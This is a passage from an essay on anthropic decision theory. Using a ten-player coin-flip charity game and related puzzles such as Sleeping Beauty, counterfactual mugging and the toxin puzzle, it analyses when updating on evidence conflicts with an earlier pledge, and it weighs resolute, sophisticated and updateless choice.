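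He blames evidential decision theory for the loss, since nobody disputes White's credence of 2/3. He is more cautious about calling the pair irrational. Rational people can do badly as a group when they want different things, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But White and Black want the same thing, as do the ten players, which makes the loss harder to excuse.

### Updating and choosing evidentially anyway

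Should Ruth then give up her credence of 0.9? DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that a mismatch with the best earlier policy doesn't show a credence to be wrong. He defends the very combination that leads to $910, in which one updates and also counts the choices of everyone who decides alike. ("EDT" is evidential decision theory.)

He begins with what an agent can choose. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that the two bets together lose money, and she commits to refusing the second. If she can't, then when she wakes she has only the second bet to consider, and she judges it a good one. The possibilities she has ruled out no longer matter to her decision. She has no reason to decide as if it were still Sunday, unless one assumes that she should.

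DiGiovanni also objects to adjusting a credence until it produces the desired behaviour. If evidential theorists shouldn't update and causal theorists should, someone unsure which theory is right, as most people are, would have to update partway. Her beliefs about the coin would also depend on whether she was altruistic, since the double counting arises only if she cares about the others' winnings. He can think of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way.

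Refusing to update doesn't guarantee good results either. In one of his examples, ten people are in a room and a coin is tossed. On heads, one of them, picked at random, wears a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who doesn't update on having a red jacket, and who thinks her choice is little evidence of what the others will choose, values the bet at about 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $1 = $4. But before the toss, the plan to accept it was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $9 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.05 to each person. Her value is too high because she leaves the number of red jackets out of both her credence and the payoff.

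This is a convincing defence of Ruth's credence, and her case is easier than Beauty's because her evidence came from an ordinary draw. Whether it also defends saying "yea" depends on what the pledge did. DiGiovanni takes a commitment to remove options, and he would have the players lock in "nay" if they could have locked in their answers. A spoken promise leaves Ruth able to say "yea", so his argument allows her to say it unless the promise itself gives her a reason not to.

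His opponents include Paul Christiano, who draws the reverse conclusion from a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose it reports that a mathematical statement is true, which you had thought 50% likely, and you can risk $1000 to win $1 by betting that it is right. Your credence is now 99%, so you should refuse. But suppose also that a huge universe contains N copies of you with the same choice, and you care about their total winnings. The calculator has reported "true" to 0.99N of them if the statement is true and to 0.01N if it is false. The expected total is 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1000, or about $0.88N, so you accept. Christiano's remedy is to keep evidential decision theory and drop the update, because the number of copies who see "true" already reflects the calculator's evidence.

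A reader of DiGiovanni's essay compared the two corrections to recipes for purple paint. One can add the red before or after the blue, but anyone who does both because each recipe has its merits won't get purple. DiGiovanni replied that he isn't trying to match the earlier plan, and that a rule for belief and a rule for choice aren't two recipes for the same thing. The analogy describes the arithmetic well, but it doesn't show which correction to leave out, and in the ten-player game the organiser's message has already introduced one of them.

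Another reader argued that agents who could modify themselves would stop updating, since that serves their present aims. Almost everyone would then descend from such agents, which would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni answered that these agents would stop updating only on what they learned after the change. Nobody bound him in advance, so the policy that suits agents with such predecessors needn't suit him.

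A lottery is a harder case for him. You care only about donations to a charity, and you can pay $10 for a 1% chance of $100. If you win, you plan to make a thousand copies of yourself, each in the state of mind you are in now. If you count possible copies as thirders count awakenings, the plan makes you 91% confident of winning (10.01/11), and the ticket seems to be worth $91 instead of $1. This is a serious objection to combining evidential choice with that way of counting. It doesn't undermine Ruth's credence, because nothing she does can change how many players there are or how the organiser picks them.

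In 2026 a LessWrong contributor extended the problem to mathematical proof. Two people each try to prove a different statement. Each statement has an independent 50% chance of being true, and each person succeeds if hers is true. Someone who has proved her statement assigns a probability of 1/2 to both being true. If she also assumes that the other person would bet as she does, the stakes seem twice as high when both are true, so she will risk $2 to win $1 on that outcome. But before the proofs, the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. If everyone who succeeds makes this bet, the pair gains $2 when both statements are true and loses $2 in each of the two cases where only one is. The policy therefore loses an average of 50 cents. Another reader noticed that this has the same structure as Conitzer's case of White and Black, with a proof in place of an awakening.

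## Which rules and payoffs create the conflict

White and Black, the copies in Yudkowsky's rooms and the ten players all face a bet that looks bad to the group beforehand and good to whoever has to decide on it. To see what these cases have in common, suppose the organiser picks *h* deciders on heads and *t* on tails. If they all say "yea", the charity gets *a* on heads and *b* on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets *c* either way.

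Before the flip, "yea" is the better pledge if

(a + b)/2 > c

A player's chance of becoming a decider is proportional to h on heads and to t on tails, so a decider's credence in tails is t/(h + t), however large the group is. If she makes a linked choice, she prefers "yea" if

(ha + tb)/(h + t) > c

In the original game, the expected donation from "yea" is $550 when the pledge is made and $910 after a decider updates. The best pledge and the decider's best choice therefore differ exactly when c, the safe donation from "nay", lies between those amounts. Both would be "yea" if c were $500 and "nay" if c were $950.

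Subtracting one side from the other gives the width of the range in which they disagree:

(ha + tb)/(h + t) − (a + b)/2 = (t − h)/(t + h) × (b − a)/2

The fraction (t − h)/(t + h) measures how much the number of deciders depends on the coin, and (b − a)/2 measures how much the value of "yea" does. Their product is the gap between the two estimates, which for the ten players is 0.8 × $450 = $360. The same formulas apply to the earlier puzzles, and in each one the value of refusing lies between the two estimates.

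| Game | Deciders in the two cases | "Yea" pays | "Nay" pays | "Yea" beforehand | "Yea" to a linked decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten players | 1 or 9 | $100 or $1000 | $700 | $550 | $910 |
| Green rooms, money | 18 or 2 | $12 or −$52 | $0 | −$20 | $5.60 |
| Green rooms, paperclips | 18 or 2 | 1 or −3 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| White and Black | 1 or 2 | −$24 or $18 | $0 | −$3 | $4 |

The conflict can arise with fewer than nine deciders. Switching from "nay" to "yea" loses $600 on heads and gains $300 on tails, so a linked decider prefers "yea" when tails has more than twice as many deciders as heads. With one decider on heads and two on tails, she is indifferent. The conflict appears with three on tails, when "yea" is worth $775 to her.

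The update does not always favour the gamble. Suppose "yea" paid $1000 on heads and $100 on tails, with one decider on heads and nine on tails, as before. The pledge "yea" would still be worth $550, but a decider would value it at $190. If the safe donation were $400, the group would pledge "yea" but each decider would want to say "nay".

The penalty for disagreement doesn't produce the conflict for a decider who links the others' answers to her own. It appears in neither inequality, because linked deciders never disagree. In *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, part of the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's dilemma, a reader blamed the penalty for the trouble in the green rooms, arguing that the rules are an indirect instruction not to update, since copies who updated differently would give conflicting answers and incur the penalty. But only copies in green rooms answer,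 and they all update the same way. If the ten-player game dropped the penalty and let the majority of deciders prevail, the figures would still be $550, $910 and $700. The penalty does matter a great deal to a decider who holds the others' answers fixed.

### Changing one rule at a time

The next table keeps the original payoffs and changes how the organiser picks the deciders or what their answers do. The last two columns give a decider's estimates after she has updated. Where each answer has its own donation, these estimates cover only the donation tied to her answer.

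| Rule | Pledge "yea" | Pledge "nay" | "Yea" to a decider | "Nay" to a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | $550 | $700 | $910 | $700 |
| Five deciders on either side of the coin | $550 | $700 | $550 | $700 |
| A separate donation for each answer | $4550 | $3500 | $910 | $700 |
| One decider, drawn at random, speaks for all | $550 | $700 | $550 | $700 |

If five people become deciders whether the coin lands heads or tails, Ruth has an even chance of being one either way, so her role is no evidence about how the coin landed. She may still assume that the other four deciders will answer as she does. That assumption causes no problem, because her weights for heads and tails match the group's.

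When donations are separate, the two calculations agree because the group, like an updated decider, gives tails nine times the weight of heads. The pledge "yea" raises (ha + tb)/2 on average, and "nay" raises c(h + t)/2. Dividing both by (h + t)/2 gives the updated decider's inequality. Another reader in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* observed that the update and the earlier plan then agree for any payoffs.

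This works only if each decider counts just the one donation that her answer triggers. If "nay" pays $950, the group should pledge "nay", which raises $4750 on average, compared with $4550 for "yea". A decider who counts only her own donation also prefers "nay", because she expects $950 from it and $910 from "yea". If she instead credits herself with all nine donations on tails, she values "yea" at 0.9 × $9000 + 0.1 × $100 = $8110 and "nay" at 0.9 × $8550 + 0.1 × $950 = $7790. She then prefers "yea", in conflict with the pledge, because she has again counted the nine deciders twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff.

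In the last row, the organiser draws one decider at random, tells her she was drawn, and uses only her answer. Ruth is equally likely to be drawn on heads and on tails, just as when he told only one decider her role. Her credence therefore stays at 0.5, and she says "nay", as planned.

It matters that he tells her. Suppose he instead asks every decider and then draws one answer out of a hat. Ruth is 90% confident of tails when she answers, but her answer is certain to count if the coin landed heads and has only a one-in-nine chance of counting if it landed tails. The probability that the coin landed heads and her answer counts is 0.1, and the probability for tails is also 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Compared with "nay", saying "yea" has an expected loss of 0.1 × $600 = $60 and an expected gain of 0.1 × $300 = $30, so "nay" is better by $30 on average, whatever the others say. Drawing one answer this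 way therefore removes the second equilibrium, in which everyone says "yea" because everyone else does.

Drawing one decider's answer from a hat doesn't help a linked chooser. If Ruth assumes that all the deciders answer alike, it doesn't matter whose answer is drawn, and her figures are again $910 and $700.

According to a reply to Psy-Kosh in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the paradox would disappear if the experimenter asked one random person. This is true if the person is drawn from the whole group, green and red alike, as the reply describes. If the organiser picks one of the ten players at random and only she answers, she should say "yea" if she is a decider and "nay" if she isn't. The charity then gets $805 on average, as it did when an outsider opened a door of her own choice, and the group would have told her beforehand to answer this way. If he draws only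 among the deciders, the best she can achieve is $700 on average.

### Evidence that the original rules leave unused

Knowing one player's role is therefore worth $105 to the group when the organiser picks her regardless of her role, and nothing when he picks her because of it. A reader of Yudkowsky's dilemma similarly argued that whether someone gets to decide depends on her evidence in a way that makes the evidence useless.

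If the organiser told each decider how many deciders there were, the charity would get $850 on average, as it would if the players pooled their evidence. The players would have agreed beforehand to say "yea" only when there were nine deciders. They would already be planning to act on this evidence, so learning the number could not give them a reason to abandon the plan.

The ten players can work out how the coin landed with much less than a full count of the deciders. It is enough for them to sit in a circle and each learn the roles of her two neighbours. On tails, only one player isn't a decider, so every decider has at least one neighbour who is, and knows that the coin landed tails. On heads, the only decider has two neighbours who aren't deciders, so she knows that it landed heads. The group earns the full $850.

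It isn't enough for each decider to learn only the role of the neighbour on her left. On tails, one decider finds that this neighbour is not a decider, which is also what the lone decider finds on heads. If she plays safe and says "nay", she contradicts the other eight and the charity gets nothing. The group would then average $350 if each decider acted on what she learned, half of what it gets if they all ignore it. Under a unanimity rule, some communication can therefore be worse than none if the players act on it carelessly.

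Players can pool their evidence by voting, without talking to each other. Suppose all ten vote and the majority's answer determines the donation. Each player votes on her own evidence, so deciders vote "yea" and the others vote "nay". On tails "yea" wins nine to one, and on heads "nay" wins by the same margin. The charity again gets $850 on average. Up to three of the nine players in the majority could vote wrongly without changing the result, whereas in the original game a single mistake on tails loses the whole donation.

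The votes that matter here are those of the players who are not deciders under the original rules. When the coin lands heads, there are nine such players, each 90% confident of heads. A majority vote among the deciders alone would leave out their evidence.

A similar proposal for Yudkowsky's rooms, also in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, gives every copy a vote and adds up the votes from both possible worlds. Eighteen copies want the deal and two don't in one world, and the numbers are reversed in the other, so the total is 20 against 20. Weighting each vote by the voter's stake, $1 in a green room and $3 in a red one, turns the result against the deal. The reader admitted that half of these voters don't exist. Adding up both worlds is the same calculation that the copies' original made before she fell asleep, and it leaves her copies' evidence unused. If the vote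 were limited to the copies who exist, they would accept the deal when it gained $12 and reject it when it would lose $52, for an average gain of $6.

### When each player keeps her own payoff

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) considered Sleeping Beauties who care only about themselves. In the discussion below it, Manfred asked what would happen if the ten players were selfish too. In this version, each decider personally receives $700 for "nay", while for "yea" she receives $100 on heads or $1000 on tails. Players who aren't deciders receive nothing.

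Before the flip, a player expects:

- from always saying "yea": 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $1000 = $455
- from always saying "nay": 0.5 × 0.1 × $700 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $700 = $350

If she becomes a decider, both figures double, to $910 and $700, so "yea" is better both before and after she learns her role. Her earlier plan gives tails nine times the weight of heads because a selfish player is nine times as likely to be paid on tails. Updating on being a decider introduces the same factor, so it is right by the standard of the earlier plan too. This holds for any payoffs and any numbers of deciders, provided that her answer affects only her own payment and that she can't influence what she gets when she isn't a decider.

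Manfred briefly thought that this might solve the original puzzle, then withdrew the idea. Armstrong pointed out that players who cared about the average payment among all ten would get the same figures, since $1000 each for nine people out of ten averages $900. Manfred replied that the original players don't care about one another's payments. They care about a charity, which receives one donation, not nine, when the coin lands tails.

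Averaging the players' payoffs ranks the policies in the coin-flip game the same way as adding them, because every round has ten players and the average is always a tenth of the total. In Sleeping Beauty, the choice between averaging and adding can matter, because the coin determines how many people there are if each awakening counts as a separate person. Armstrong shows that the price Beauty will pay for a coupon worth £1 on tails depends on whom she includes in the average. If she includes only her awakenings, she breaks even at 50p. If she also includes Ω people outside the experiment, the break-even price is (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. This is about 64p with eight outsiders and approaches 67p as Ω grows, which is the break-even price for someone who adds up all the gains.

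Selfishness is also ambiguous for copies. In Armstrong's 2011 essay, selfish Beauties pay up to 50p, but his later paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Suppose that heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an identical Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. A "physically selfish" Beauty doesn't care what happens in a heads world that contains only Snow White. At a price of X pounds, her expected gain is −X/4 + (1 − X)/2, so she buys below 67p. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty counts whoever exists on heads as herself. Her expected gain is −X/2 + (1 − X)/2, so she buys only below 50p.

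Ruth doesn't face that choice. If Tom is the only decider on heads, he gets the money and she doesn't, whatever theory of personal identity she holds. A reader of the 2011 essay raised a related case with a hundred strangers. An experimenter flips a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. The reader worried that Armstrong's rule for selfish agents would average only over those who hear "heads", which would lower the limit to 50 cents. Armstrong replied that the average should cover everyone, which brings the limit back to 99 cents. A selfish person planning before the flip would also do best with that limit, because she is 99 times as likely to hear "heads" when it is true as when it is false.

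Changing who gets paid, rather than the players' motives, removes the conflict. Suppose the ten players are selfish but the organiser splits the original donation equally among all of them, whether or not they were deciders. Before the flip, a player expects $55 from pledging "yea" and $70 from pledging "nay". When she becomes a decider and assumes that the other deciders will answer as she does, she expects $91 from "yea" and still $70 from "nay". She again wants to break her pledge of "nay", because in rounds where she isn't a decider she still bears a tenth of the cost of somebody else's "yea".

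### The conditions for a conflict

The number of deciders must depend on the coin, because otherwise becoming a decider would be no evidence of how it landed. The stakes must not grow with the number of deciders, so the nine deciders on tails settle a single donation, as the one decider on heads does. If each answer brought its own donation, the group would weight tails as heavily as an updated decider does. The deciders must also be unable to pool what they know, because otherwise the best plan would already tell them to act on it. If these conditions hold and "yea" pays more on one side of the coin than on the other, then for some range of safe donations, a decider who links the others' answers to her own will want to break the group's best pledge.

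## Why a decider might keep the pledge

In a game that meets those conditions, Ruth expects $910 from "yea" and $700 from "nay" if the other deciders answer as she does. But she has pledged "nay", and she might keep the pledge on any of four grounds:

- She expects the others to keep it.
- She gave her word.
- She adopted a good plan, and a good plan has authority over the choices it covers.
- She ought to judge her answer by the probabilities that held before the flip, whatever she has learned since.

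If a decider chooses independently, expecting the others to keep the pledge is reason enough to keep it herself, because a lone "yea" is worth only $10. If her choice is linked to theirs, she expects them to keep the pledge if she keeps it and break it if she breaks it, so she needs a reason that doesn't depend on predicting what they will do.

### What a promise adds

The ten players care only about the donation, so the rules of the game don't allow Ruth to weigh a dislike of breaking her promise. A broken promise in itself takes no money from the charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, concerns about integrity arguably belong among the outcomes that an agent compares. If the game allowed this, and avoiding a broken promise were worth more than $210 to Ruth, she would say "nay" even as a linked chooser.

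A promise might also bind Ruth, whatever she cares about, until everyone who received it releases her. The other deciders would release her, since each of them also ranks unanimous "yea" above unanimous "nay". A player with no say is 90% confident of heads, so that player would not. Every round has at least one such player, so the players would never all release Ruth. The ethics of promising therefore gives her a reason to keep the pledge, and linking the choices doesn't weaken it, but it doesn't show that "nay" serves her goal better.

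### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Ruth can foresee before the flip that becoming a decider will change her ranking. Decision theorists distinguish three ways to deal with a foreseeable change like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. He would most like to hear them without being tied up and then sail home, but their song will make him want to stay on their island for good.

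A naive chooser treats every sequence of choices as open to him. A naive Ulysses sets off unbound, meaning to sail on, and stays on the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and rules out any plan he won't follow. That leaves Ulysses two options, staying on the island or going home tied to the mast, and he tells his crew to tie him. A resolute chooser sticks to the strategy he first judged best. Ruth is a better candidate for this than Ulysses because she wants the same thing throughout, while the Sirens' song changes what he wants.

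Suppose that all ten players are of the same type and that deciders make linked choices.

| Type of player | Before the flip | As deciders | Charity's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pledge "nay" and trust the pledge | say "yea" | $550 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind themselves | expect one another to say "yea" | say "yea" | $550 |
| Sophisticated, with a penalty on "yea" that costs $50 to set up | buy the penalty | say "nay" | $650 |
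| Resolute | pledge "nay" | say "nay" | $700 |

People choose to face such penalties in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement and joins a scheme that charges her heavily for early withdrawals. If she hates breaking promises, a promise to a concerned friend might have the same effect at no cost.

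For the ten players, the penalty has to come out of the donation, because a fine on Ruth's own savings wouldn't affect her decision. Suppose they sign a contract under which the charity loses a fixed sum if any decider says "yea". A linked decider compares $910 minus that sum with $700, so any sum above $210 keeps her to the pledge. If the contract instead charges for each "yea", she expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 charges, so a charge of $26 is enough. The charity never loses the money, because nobody says "yea". The players should be willing to pay up to $150 a round for the contract, the difference between $700 and $550.

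Resolute players avoid that expense only if the other players are resolute too. If one resolute player joins nine naive ones, she says "nay" while they say "yea", and the average donation is $130, compared with $550 if all ten were naive.

Few people seem to choose in the sophisticated way. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, the economists Hey and Lotito report an experiment that recorded subjects' decisions and how they valued their options. Slightly more subjects were naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. If the same holds for the ten players, most of them wouldn't think of buying a penalty, and whether the pledge survived would depend on how many were resolute.

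### Whether a plan can outrank a preference

Being resolute has advantages, but it may still be irrational at the moment of acting. The standard test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will already have been paid or not, so drinking would only make you ill. But if you foresee that you won't drink it, you can hardly intend to.

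David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person drinks the toxin. On their view, being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it leads to an act that doesn't. Someone who sticks to the plans she did well to adopt will get the million. Many philosophers think the view is wrong because it implies that drinking is rational.

Ruth can justify keeping her pledge more easily than someone could justify drinking the toxin. Nobody pays the ten players for their intentions. Her "nay" also raises the donation by $600 if the coin landed heads and she is the only decider, whereas drinking the toxin never does any good. She could therefore treat her plan as binding without agreeing that anyone should drink.

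Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest authority. He thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that a planner should consider how she will see matters when the plan is complete. This explains why the reluctant saver should start saving, because she will regret it if she gives in every month. It gives Ruth much less reason to keep the pledge. If the deciders say "nay" and she then learns how the coin landed, nine times in ten she will find that "yea" would have brought in $300 more, whereas she will regret a "yea" only one time in ten. She would prefer having kept the pledge only if she looked back over many rounds together, which Bratman's condition doesn't require.

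The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to resolute choice on the grounds that if a preference takes everything into account, including the value of keeping commitments, it is hard to see what choosing against it could mean. Perhaps defenders of resolute choice are thinking of people whose later choices aren't really free because making the plan has already settled them, but then there is no decision left to advise on.

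Contracts raise the same issue, and *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) contains a formal argument for complying with them. One party accepts or rejects a contract, and the second party then either performs it or exploits the first. A resolute second party who plans to comply gets the contract accepted and so gains from the deal. The argument fails when the planned exploitation is mild enough that the first party would accept anyway, because the second party then does at least as well by exploiting as by complying. This exception doesn't apply to the ten players, because they share one payoff and no scheme for pledging "nay" and then departing from it raises the expected donation.

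### A plan that nobody can carry out

It is odd to need resoluteness here, because its best-known defenders use it to protect theories of choice that break the axioms of expected utility, while the ten players obey those axioms and update by Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates the theorem that economists usually cite in favour of that rule: a single agent is dynamically consistent if and only if she can be represented as a Bayesian updater. Dynamic consistency means roughly that if she would prefer act A to act B after some news, then before the news she already preferred a plan to do A if it came to an otherwise identical plan to do B.

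Ruth passes this test. The plan "everyone says 'yea' in rounds where Ruth is a decider, and 'nay' in all other rounds" has an expected value before the flip of 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, so she ranked it above "always nay" from the start, and becoming a decider didn't reverse her preferences. But the other players can't carry out this plan, because they don't know whether Ruth is a decider, and each of them would prefer a different plan built around her own role. "Always nay" was the best plan that ten people in separate rooms could carry out.

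Ruth's earlier self would also have liked "yea" in the rounds where Ruth is a decider. She gave it up because she couldn't have it without also getting "yea" in the rounds where somebody else decides alone. Ruth's learning her role doesn't help the other players tell those rounds apart. This answers part of the complaint that the pledge subjects Ruth to the judgment of someone who knew less.

A decider who links her choice to the others' may reply that she isn't proposing a plan for other rounds. She wants the deciders in this round to say "yea", and she assumes they will if she does. Statisticians often face a similar problem when they choose a rule for acting on data before they see any, then want to depart from it once the data are in. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls a rule "credible" if its user will never want to depart from it in this way, and says that choosing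 a rule in advance makes most sense for someone who can commit to it. The group's plan to say "nay" is credible for deciders who choose independently and trust one another, but it isn't credible for deciders who link their choices, so they need some other reason to follow it.

### Acting on the prior

Wei Dai proposed such a reason on LessWrong, in work prompted by puzzles about anthropic reasoning. Under his updateless decision theory, an agent identifies the policy that is best by her prior probabilities and does what it prescribes for her position. A decider who follows this theory says "nay".

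This resembles resolute choice, but it doesn't need an earlier plan. Suppose the organiser takes ten strangers to their rooms without letting them meet. They have made no promise and adopted no plan, yet an updateless decider would still say "nay". The two views also part ways if the group did meet and pledged "yea" through an error in its arithmetic. For deciders who make linked choices, the four grounds then give this advice:

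| Ground | The group pledged "nay" | The group never met | The group pledged "yea" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others will keep the pledge | no help | no pledge | no help |
| A promise | "nay" | no promise | "yea" |
| The authority of a good plan | "nay" | no plan | no good plan |
| The prior probabilities | "nay" | "nay" | "nay" |

The last column depends on Gauthier and McClennen's view that a plan has authority only if adopting it was a good choice. It also depends on the deciders' choices being linked. An updateless decider who held the others fixed at "yea" would also say "yea", since a lone "nay" lowers the expected donation.

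### A million players

The pledge is harder to keep in Benya's version of the game, which has a million players. The coin has a 1 in 1000 chance of landing heads. The organiser asks every player if it lands heads and one random player if it lands tails, and humanity survives only if everyone he asks names the side that came up.

A player whom he asks can compare the two routes by which this could have happened:

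- heads, and he asks her: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- tails, and he asks her: 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000000999

To the decider, heads is now about 1001 times as likely as tails, so she is 99.9% confident of heads. If every player would answer as she does, H now looks as safe to her as T did before the flip.

If everyone answers T in a million runs of this game, the coin lands tails in about 999,000 runs and humanity survives, and it lands heads in about 1000 and humanity perishes. A particular player has to answer in all of the heads runs, but on average in only one of the tails runs, so the policy fails in about 1000 of the 1001 runs in which she answers. If everyone answered H instead, the policy would succeed in about 1000 of her 1001 runs, but humanity would perish in about 999,000 runs, almost all of which she would spend waiting in her room.

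Trust in the others is a much weaker reason to keep the pledge here than in the ten-player game. If the others would all answer T, a player who answers H cannot succeed, because their answers spoil the result if the coin landed heads. Answering T succeeds if the coin landed tails, so T is better, but only by a chance of about 1 in 1000. If she instead assigns a probability P to the others all answering H if the coin landed heads, H succeeds with probability 0.999 × P, so it is better once P exceeds about 0.001. In the ten-player game, for a decider who was sure that the others would all agree with one another, H became better only once she thought it about 45% likely that they had switched.

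Benya argues for answering T because the players reason alike. If the coin had landed tails and the organiser had asked somebody else, that person would have reasoned in the same way and reached the same answer. This player's conclusion therefore applies to that case too, so she must take it into account. Nobody in that case has the experience of being this particular player and hearing the question, but Benya argues that this makes no difference, because the reasoning has the same output whether or not anyone consciously goes through it.

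The argument is weakest in the step from the link to the weights. A player can agree that her conclusion extends to people in other possible cases and still give those cases no weight, since the organiser asked her and she therefore knows that he didn't ask somebody else alone. The link establishes what her policy would bring about in those cases, but it doesn't give her a reason to care about them. To get T, she has to count them at their prior probability, which is the updateless standard itself.

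### When the other side of the coin is gone

Benya calls this game a probably counterfactual mugging, after a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Nesov's puzzle, Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

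Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4950, and refusing is worth nothing. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party that would cost her $1000 if she refused. Nesov rules that out by supposing you hear of the game only after the toss. He adds that the coin is deterministic, so no copy of you in another world collects the $10,000.

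In Nesov's puzzle, once you know how the coin landed, the side on which paying would help has probability zero. In the other games, the corresponding side is still possible. Ruth gives heads a probability of 0.1, and a player in the game for a million gives tails about 0.001. Each of them might be the person whose answer the pledge is meant to get right.

That difference is smaller than it looks. In nine of the ten heads cases, somebody other than Ruth decides alone, and she can rule out all nine when she becomes a decider. "Nay" does worse than "yea" on average in the remaining cases, so all of its advantage comes from cases she knows did not happen. In the game for a million, the player can likewise rule out 999,999 of the million ways the coin might have landed tails.

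A firmer difference between the game and Nesov's puzzle is what determines the result on heads. When somebody else is the only decider on heads, that person hears the message and gives an answer that determines the donation. In Nesov's puzzle nobody answers on heads, and Omega's prediction is used instead. A person who doubts that any prediction could match her choices so closely has a reason to refuse Omega that doesn't apply to the pledge.

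Those who would pay usually appeal to the kind of person one would want to be. In the discussion below Nesov's puzzle, one reader imagined Omega saying instead that the coin landed heads, but you get nothing because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Another reader answered that in the actual puzzle the coin has already landed tails, so paying now can't earn anything.

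A symmetrical version makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Whichever side comes up, people who pay gain $9900, while people who care only about that side refuse and get nothing. This is a good argument for following a policy, because paying doesn't trade a loss on one side for a gain on the other. The case resembles the bookmaker's bet that left ten linked deciders with $600 in every round when they could have had $700.

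### Is a better-informed decider bound?

Suppose another being gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you expect to meet this being with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Refusing becomes better once p exceeds about 33%. An updateless agent isn't supposed to defend paying Omega on the grounds that she knows which of the two she has met. Her answer depends on how likely she thought each meeting was beforehand.

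Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on formal versions of updateless choice, develops this into a general criticism. An agent who chooses her policy using her prior may choose it in ignorance. But if she keeps learning before she commits, she may learn things that undermine her ability to coordinate with her counterfactual selves. He describes two drivers heading towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. If both rush to commit to driving straight before learning what the other will do, they crash. A contributor to the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* writes that "eventually your prior needs to end", probably long before one knows enough to commit forever.

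Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. She learns whatever she can and responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that someone must still decide which facts an action should depend on. Soto added that no rule does this for every prior, so agents with different priors may clash.

The criticism seems right for open-ended commitments, but it applies only weakly to the ten players. They share a prior that covers twenty equally likely cases and includes the message each of them may receive. Something unforeseen could still happen. For example, Ruth might hear through the wall that the organiser has made Tom a decider as well, and she would then know that the coin landed tails. Even then, she should say "nay" if the others haven't heard anything and are keeping the pledge, because her "yea" would reduce the donation to nothing.

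Will MacAskill devised a harsher test, which *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* retells in a modified form. You must open one of two transparent boxes. The right one will spray you with glitter that takes hours to clean up, and the left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to open the right box. It would have left the box empty if it had expected you to open the left one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged in advance, always opening the left box is the better policy, as long as you would accept that tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning. So if a theory requires you to follow the policy that is best in advance, you should open the left box even though you can see the bomb.

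Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection. The essay proposes that we stop calling the choice rational in the ordinary sense. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance is often wise, so one might make a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to bind oneself to do. Opening the left box would then be an act of loyalty to one's past self. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't solve the problem Ruth faced in the debate about resolute choice. If she can't go back on her commitment, she has no choice to make, and if she can, she still needs a reason to keep it.

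Wei Dai raises a different worry, about people with selfish values. *Where do selfish values come from?* considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first cares about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. The third begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about those who haven't made the same observation. The first and third refuse to pay Omega. The second can pay, but human beings aren't born with such a description of themselves. A selfish person who notices that her values shift as she learns might freeze her current values or undo the shifts. If she undoes all of them, she is no longer selfish. Dai reaches no conclusion about which she should do.

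One can also describe Ruth's update as a change in what she cares about. If she cared only about donations in rounds where she was a decider, she would choose "yea" without updating, as the selfish players do. But the rules make her care just as much about rounds where she isn't a decider, so although Dai's worry is a reason to doubt updateless choice in general, it doesn't give Ruth a reason to break this pledge.

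The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends counting possible observers as thirders do, grants that his way of forming credences sometimes leads people to act against the policy they would have chosen beforehand. But he thinks such inconsistencies arise under many views, so they are weak evidence against any one way of forming beliefs. Someone who wants to avoid them can choose updatelessly without changing her credences.

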